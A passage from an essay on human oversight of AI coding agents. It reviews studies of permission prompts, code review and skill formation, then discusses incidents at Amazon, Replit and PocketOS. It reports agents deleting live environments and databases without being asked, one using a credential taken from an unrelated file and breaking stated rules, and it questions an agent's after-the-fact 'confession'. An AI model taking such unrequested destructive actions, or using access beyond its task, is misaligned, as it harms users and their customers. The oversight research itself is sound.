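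Anthropic attributes this to experienced users changing their method. A beginner who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and letting the agent run is closer to Sheridan's supervisory control than approving each step is. However, the figures compare people with different levels of experience rather than following the same people over time. Users who disliked the agent may have quit long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have given it harder tasks.

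The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that the user saved the work from a mistake. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which often leaves little time to catch a mistake in progress. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

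### Goals and single steps

Programmers reject coding agents' plans far more often than their actions, and they step in mainly over the direction of the work. This might suggest that people are good at judging goals and bad at judging single steps, though that conclusion may not follow. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

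In the same survey, developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully did not seem more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who were not (70% compared with 43%). The researchers suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

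People sometimes judge single steps far better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

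The two experiments used different people and different kinds of bad action, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much. But Yan's participants had some clear advantages, since they saw each action in plain language and faced only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for actions that were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of harmless ones. People may be bad at judging steps mainly when the steps are numerous, technical and almost always safe, as a coding agent's steps normally are.

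Yan also tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. A second group set a standing rule (always allow, ask first or never allow) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel safe enough to say yes. Yan put some later recruits straight into this group instead of assigning them at random, and general rules differ from a plan for a particular task. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that people protect themselves better by thinking at a higher level.

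A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people judge plans well. Programmers may turn down a plan because they have changed their mind, want a different style or forgot to mention something, and those who asked for a plan probably expect to revise it. Anthropic planted a known danger in the permission prompts and counted who caught it. None of these studies did the same with plans, so nobody knows how many of the 61% that users accept are bad.

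A developer can also approve a good plan and miss a bad step. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. But agents depart from their plans, and a plan can omit an important detail. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a project's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Most people would approve the goal of cleaning up old branches. The specification error was in the agent's assumption about which branches to delete, and a reviewer could have seen it only in the command.

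The classifier has trouble with the same gap. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Only the user knows what "clean up" was meant to cover. Users may therefore protect themselves best by clearly stating the limits of a request at the start, because the classifier can use them at every later step.

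### Reviewing the finished change

Programmers can leave defects in an agent's code even at the last checkpoint, which should be the easiest because the work is complete and nobody has to hurry. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each received six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants had the full requirements and were warned that passing the checks did not prove the code correct. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the faulty code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

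The main problem was the choice of checks, not a lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those.

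Participants caught 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. The improvement may reflect practice as well as feedback. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the idea that one success is enough to restore trust.

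Each task involved a single function, and real changes are often far larger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce. Reviewers also seem to comment less per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, by June 2026, human reviewers made 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes written with AI as they had made on all changes in early 2024. On changes with no detectable use of AI, the figure was 46%.

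The share of non-AI changes that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%, but reviewers were apparently less attentive. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, however. Reviewers may leave fewer because the code has fewer small faults, or because software now points those out.

Human reviewers often missed bugs even before coding agents arrived. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, that found 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. Agents give reviewers more code to read and leave them knowing less about how it was written.

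### Making the agent's work easier to follow

If people miss errors because an agent's record is long and tedious, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that browses the web to answer questions. They first compared three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants identified wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

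The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, with links to the evidence for each item, and tested it on 12 new people against an ordinary record of the agent's steps. When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the record, a difference of two answers out of 48, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real gain. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). This rise in misplaced confidence is a warning, because a row of green ticks can reassure people without giving them a better reason to believe the answer.

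Another approach is to interrupt people less often, at better moments. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has. In the survey behind its design, 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that would pass review. Such a system can learn from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If so, the system could learn to stop asking questions that the user was too tired to read.

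Showing programmers something concrete, such as a diff, may be more useful than showing them a summary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. It is unclear from the survey whether inspecting diffs made developers more careful or careful developers were more likely to inspect them.

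### What an approval proves

A permission prompt also creates a record that the programmer approved the action. If the agent then wrecks a live database, that record makes the programmer easy to blame and puts them at risk of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The approval shows that the programmer had a chance to stop the command, but after 50 similar prompts it is poor evidence that they understood it, and the company that designed the prompts has good reason to know this. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not by itself make the user's responsibility meaningful.

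Auto mode moves some of the responsibility to Anthropic, which now decides what the classifier lets through by default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Although its own results showed people failing at review, a programmer who reads three important commands in a day is much better placed to judge them than one who clicks through a hundred routine ones. The advice depends on people recognising the important cases, and the survey evidence on this is discouraging. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

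Only 41 of the 203 developers in that survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, a team may not be able to find out afterwards what the programmer asked for, what the agent ran and what anyone approved, much as the Strasbourg investigators could not recover the captain's settings.

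## What skill a programmer still needs

The pilots who struggled to navigate in the 747 simulator had at least learned to fly without automation early in their careers. A programmer starting today can leave the coding to an agent from the first week, and may never build the skills that earlier programmers gained by writing code. How much this matters depends on what someone needs to know to direct an agent and check its work. Some people think this still requires knowing how to program, while others think it mainly requires understanding the problem the program is meant to solve.

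### Learning with a chat assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much programmers learn when AI helps them. The 52 programmers were given two small tasks that required Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and the first task was to print a timer every second while other parts of the program ran. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could use written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help from AI.

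The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding and explaining faults) and narrowest on reading code.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more about debugging because they had more to debug. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. To fix some of these errors, people had to work out how the library works, such as when they gave Trio a function that had already started instead of the function itself. If this explanation is right, an assistant that prevents beginners' mistakes also removes some of the practice they need to catch the assistant's mistakes later.

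More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced programmers may therefore also learn less about an unfamiliar tool if they let AI handle it.

Not everyone who used the assistant did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used it:

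| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
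| Kept asking the assistant to find or check for faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code rather than typing it. But people chose their own method, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener or better programmers. Some rows include only two people, so the averages for individual rows mean little.

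The session took about an hour, and the quiz came right after the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. The participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it again at work. They also used a chat assistant, and many still wrote much of the code themselves. Shen and Tamkin expected an agent to harm learning more, because its users need to do even less.

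### Learning with an agent

In a later trial, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their program and added new features to it without the agent.

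The agent users finished their first version sooner and it was more accurate, but they knew less about it. When asked which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their program, they chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot users and 50% for guessing. Part of the gap between the two groups is unsurprising, since people remember what they wrote. More worryingly, the agent users could identify the purpose of a piece of their code only 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot users.

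The two groups did equally well, at 74% and 75%, at predicting how the game would behave if someone changed a line of code. Of all the questions, these come closest to what a supervisor has to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding the code.

Nor were agent users significantly worse at adding the new features. A statistical model estimated how the agent affected their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. It put the gain from starting with better code at 0.177, the loss from weaker comprehension at 0.204, and any remaining effect at 0.065:

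0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065 = 0.038

The total is too small to distinguish from chance. The split is also uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign students to a tool but could not assign their comprehension. Still, the split offers a plausible explanation for why poor understanding can go unnoticed: the agent leaves people with good code, which makes up for how little they know about it.

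In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better. But among agent users, this knowledge did not predict how good the first version was. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game could not have told the strong programmers from the weak ones.

Neither trial followed experienced staff who used agents for months on code they knew well. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with experienced developers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, but that trial measured speed. Using the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the mistaken belief is still a reason to be careful with developers' own reports of how AI affects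 their work, including their skill.

### Who gets good results from an agent

Learning less about the code is less of a problem if people can direct an agent well without that knowledge. The largest study of this is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

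A Claude model read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. Other automated graders decided whether the session had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user achieved what they set out to do and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as a passing test, a saved change or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
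| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed with no code written, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Many sessions left no firm evidence of success or failure, so the low rates of verified success do not mean that most sessions failed. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the task is enough to get most of the benefit. Experts also got more work out of each prompt, typically 12 actions by the agent compared with about five for novices.

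People outside software did nearly as well as programmers. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by people in software jobs ended in verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic concludes that success depends on understanding the problem rather than on training in coding. Its example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must apply and spots the case it gets wrong.

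The grading weakens this conclusion. Expertise and success were rated from the same transcripts, so part of the link between them could come from the grading method. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. When a session goes badly, the user may get corrected more and look like a novice. Another sign was what the user asked Claude to check. Someone who asks for tests will tend to get passing tests, which count as firm evidence of success even if the code is no better than anyone else's.

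Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. This helps rule out that experts chose easier tasks, but it does not make the two grades independent. Anthropic also checked its graders against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. No such record exists for how much a user knows. To measure that independently, researchers would have to test people before they start.

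The ratings also mix two kinds of knowledge. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at that task. So in many sessions, expertise at the task must be largely coding expertise. The comparison between occupations avoids this problem but has others. A model inferred people's jobs from their sessions and could do so only about 70% of the time. A scientist or analyst who chooses to use a coding agent may also program quite well.

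For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 students separate tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning. The students then looked at sample applications and tried to get an AI system to reproduce them, without seeing the code. A person scored the results. These scores correlated at 0.39 with computer science and 0.29 with writing, so on their own the two tests accounted for about 15% and 8% of the variation, respectively. Computer science still predicted success after the researchers allowed for general reasoning.

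This knowledge helped even people who could not read the code. They may have been better at breaking an application into parts or at guessing what caused a visible fault. Balepur and colleagues found no such advantage for the first version of their game, perhaps because they gave students a written list of requirements. About 79% of the prompts to the agent copied from that list. Knowing how software works may matter more when people have to write the requirements themselves.

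### Vague instructions

An agent that gets a vague instruction can ask what the user meant or guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a development system. They wrote each job in 32 ways, by combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two settings, one contained and one where a mistake would affect other people:

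4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job

69 × 32 = 2,208 instructions

The system and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so any difference in the results came from the wording. Five combinations of agent and model carried out the instructions in a sealed test environment, with permission prompts switched off. A program then checked what each agent had changed.

One of the jobs was to silence a known alert on a development system. This invented pair shows how the instruction might vary:

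- **Vague:** "Turn off that old alert."
- **Exact:** "Silence the alert disk-usage-high on the development server dev-2 for 24 hours. Leave all other alerts on."

The vague version leaves both the action and the target open. "Turn off" could mean silencing the alert for a while or deleting it, and several alerts may be old. The second gap turned out to be much more dangerous. The following figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted:

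| | Clearest target | Vaguest target | Clearest action | Vaguest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% | 31.9% | 50.4% |

An agent can often work out from context what to do with an alert if the instruction identifies only one. But when several alerts fit the description, the system may contain nothing to show which one the user meant. The agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. A more capable agent might guess better, but it would still need to ask the user to be sure.

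The agents asked in anywhere from 1.7% of runs for one combination to 44.5% for another. They asked more as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which alert?" is an easy question to ask, but they did not ask steadily more as the action became vaguer. The stakes made almost no difference to how often they went ahead, which was 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% in the riskier one. The software around the model also mattered. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own agent, Codex, but in only 10.5% inside another agent, OpenCode.

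The agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the combination. The researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose, so these figures don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. At least two of the three models were also small, and stronger models may ask more questions. Permission prompts would have given a person a chance to stop the mistakes, but the experiment with planted commands suggests that people would have missed many of them.

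To write the exact version, a user has to know the alert's name, which server it is on, and that other alerts could be affected. This knowledge is specific to the system. An accountant who fully understands reconciliation, or a good programmer who is new to the company, may not know that the company has two databases with similar names.

### Writing the specification first

Some teams try to prevent guessing through specification-driven development. Before the agent starts, they write down what the software should do, what limits it must stay within and how they will check it. They keep this specification alongside the code and update it over time. Agents produce the code, tests and documentation from it.

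The opposite approach is vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want in conversation, tries the result and keeps asking for changes until it feels right. This can be fast, but the reasons for each decision remain in a chat that people rarely keep, so a colleague who later finds an odd piece of code cannot tell whether anyone wanted it. Díaz and colleagues argue that a specification gives people and agents something like a contract that a reviewer can judge the work against. They acknowledge that the idea comes mostly from practitioners' reports, talks and tools, and that they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured its effects.

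Experienced developers already do something similar on a smaller scale. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 of them supervise agents on their own projects, then analysed online discussions among other developers. Sheridan treated planning and instructing as separate steps, but for these developers the written plan usually served as the instruction. It could state which files the agent could change, what it must leave alone and what the result should look like. Some developers in the online discussions also wrote an outline of the code for the agent to fill in.

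A good plan reduced the need for supervision but did not end it. One developer said a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that he saw the gaps only when he reviewed the result. Planning also took technical knowledge, since a person who has never looked at the code can hardly list the files an agent may change. Some developers in the online discussions read the code while the agent worked, or wrote the hardest parts themselves, partly so that they would still understand the system.

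### Coding skill or knowledge of the problem

If Bainbridge's argument holds for programming, supervising an agent requires skill at writing code, but programmers lose that skill, or never gain it, when the agent writes the code. Some Anthropic employees have said they fear losing the deeper skills they need both to write code and to criticise it.

The two learning trials show that people who delegate coding learn less about the code they are working on. They do not show that experienced programmers lose what they already know, because neither trial measured the same programmers before and after a long period of working with agents. The evidence from pilots makes such a loss plausible, especially for the thinking parts of the job.

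There is also some evidence that the skill helps with supervision. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo by a programmer with more than 20 years' experience, lists mistakes the author caught in agents' work. When one job ran out of memory, for instance, the agent gave it more memory instead of finding out why it needed so much. Experience mattered most for code that worked but would be hard to change later, a problem a team might not discover for weeks or months. The memo describes one person's experience. Agents have improved a great deal since it was written in March 2025, so some of these mistakes are probably rarer now.

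Anthropic's analysis is the main evidence for the opposite view, that knowledge of the problem can replace coding skill. In it, the gap between occupations was narrow, which is hard to explain if only trained programmers can direct an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues' study of planted defects also offers some support, because an accountant could have discovered, without reading any code, that the program ignored refunds.

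But a session can count as a success in Anthropic's data even if the code is insecure or will be very hard to change. The company could not see what happened to the code afterwards, so we can learn little from its results about the slow problems where experience was most valuable, according to the memo.

Each view seems right about different errors. Someone who knows the problem can catch mistakes that show in what the program does, if they think to test the right case. Catching mistakes that don't show, such as a security hole or a needlessly complicated design, takes someone or something that can judge the code itself. Knowing the problem may be enough for a small script that one person uses for a month, but relying on that alone is much riskier for a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

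Other AI systems could increasingly check an agent's work. Anthropic's classifier already stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months analyzed. If this continues, supervisors may need less coding skill. They will still have to say which alert they mean, because an agent cannot always find that out without asking.

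Automation may also erode knowledge of the problem. The accountant in Anthropic's example presumably knows the rules of reconciliation because she has reconciled many accounts. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent analysing data and writing documents roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%. If agents take over that work too, the next generation of accountants could have the same difficulty as the programmers who learned Trio with an assistant.

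## When coding agents broke live systems: who was held responsible

An agent that misunderstands an instruction does little damage if it can only edit a copy of the code, but far more if it has access to a live system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database in July 2025, despite an explicit freeze on changes. Incidents at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026 left a fuller public record of who could have prevented the damage and who took the blame.

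### Kiro deletes an environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service runs. Customers in parts of mainland China lost the service for 13 hours.

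According to Wang and colleagues, the engineers had assigned Kiro to fix a bug. If so, the failure was probably a specification error. Rebuilding an environment from scratch can clear a fault, but it is a bad way to repair a service that people are using. The exact instruction is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ruled out rebuilding.

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this one would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro seems to have inherited an account that was not subject to the two-person rule. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed the rule, which may suggest that it overcame a restriction on the account.

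Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned off the authorisation requests. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", so probably nobody was checking each step. Amazon has not said how long the deletion took, so we can't tell whether an engineer who was watching could have interrupted it. A second approver would not have needed to act quickly, because they would have checked the action before the agent deleted anything.

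### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon replied publicly the day after the report, blaming the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

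The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. Employees told the Financial Times that this was the second disruption in recent months involving one of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon then published a reply calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are consistent only if the second incident happened outside AWS.

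Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but notes that an AI agent made this one. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to fix a fault that way. Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame a product it sells. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

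Amazon's label of "user error" fits poorly with its statement that the permissions were broader than expected. If the engineer did not know what the account allowed, they lacked some of the knowledge that fair blame requires. Amazon has not said who configured the account. Its public explanation therefore protects Kiro's reputation by shifting blame to the person using it, much as Elish describes. But Amazon did not name the engineer, and it changed its controls afterwards, so it seems to have treated the incident internally as a failure of those controls.

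### The March outages

Amazon's shopping site had several serious failures in early March 2026. In one, customers could not check out for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is usually optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI.

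In the note, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, but an approval specifically for AI-assisted work would be new. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

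Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements were false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said its own systems then let the error spread further than they should have.

The note is good evidence that a senior manager planned or announced a sign-off rule, but not that the rule took effect. Amazon may have dropped it, or may not regard it as new. If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is correct, the AI supplied only advice, and the engineer, who was in direct control, made a mistake by trusting wrong information. Requiring a signature on AI-written code might not have prevented this.

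### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

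The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes, when it found that some login details did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send each other commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, and the backups were lost with it. Crane said this took nine seconds.

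When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every rule it was given. Many news reports repeated this "confession". Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer, whether or not it matches what led to the action.

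The rule that the agent quoted was also narrower than the confession implied. It forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a database volume is not a git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule to something even more destructive, though its wording didn't cover the deletion. Wang and colleagues make the broader point that a prohibition in a prompt is only one request that the agent weighs against others. Crane reached much the same conclusion, and wants the limits enforced by the services that agents use.

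### Nine seconds or 48 hours

A person watching the agent could hardly have stopped it in time. Suppose a programmer needed 3 seconds to notice the request, 10 to understand it and 2 to press stop:

3 + 10 + 2 = 15 seconds, which is more than 9

Even a faster programmer might have failed, because stopping the agent does not necessarily recall a request that another company's computers have already received.

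The last good chance to prevent the damage came before the agent sent the request. Cursor's 2025 documentation said that any shell command an agent suggests needs approval by default, but that users "who accept the risk" could turn this off. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had done so. Blame depends a good deal on whether someone had chosen to let the agent run commands unchecked, someone approved this command, or the approval check failed.

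Railway could have made the speed of the deletion almost irrelevant. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway publicly within 10 minutes, and 48 hours is 2,880 minutes:

10 minutes, which is far less than 2,880

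With the same delay on the API, he could have reversed the deletion even though nobody had been watching the agent.

Eleven days earlier, a customer had reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, choosing the wrong one of two volumes and deleting live data through the same API. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Amazon had defended its AI tool by arguing that a human could have made the same mistake. At Railway, the customer's mistake counts against the host, because it shows that people also needed deletions to be delayed.

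Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Crane were in touch. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained. That probably refers to the old backup, because Railway said the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

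The lost data was therefore recoverable all along, although Crane did not know this and Railway could not confirm it for more than 30 hours. In less than a day, the rental companies had suffered harm that recovering the data could not undo. Customers were arriving on Saturday to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were.

### Sharing out the blame for PocketOS

Four organisations could have prevented the loss or made it less serious:

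| Organisation | What it controlled | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it kept the token, what the agent could reach, and how recent its separate backups were | Blamed Railway and Cursor |
| Cursor | How its editor checked commands before running them | None by the time of The Deep Dive's report |
| Anthropic | How readily its model took destructive steps that nobody had requested | None by the time of The Deep Dive's report |
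| Railway | What its tokens allowed and whether customers could undo a deletion | Recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API |

Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were built into the service and exposed every customer. Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token, a description that assigns both the agent and the token to the customer. But he also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route that lacked the delay, which was Railway's responsibility.

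They also disagreed about the token. Crane complained that all of Railway's tokens had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but conceded that the process did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might have prevented this deletion, but it might not have if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live system, because none of the levels Abdelwahab lists separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume.

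Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that other people on X put more of the blame on PocketOS. The company had given important work to an agent, although agents were known to make things up and depart from their instructions. It had also left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, yet PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere. As far as anyone knows, Crane did not approve the deletion, but he was responsible for much of the setup that made it possible. He is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone, even though he did not know what the token could do.

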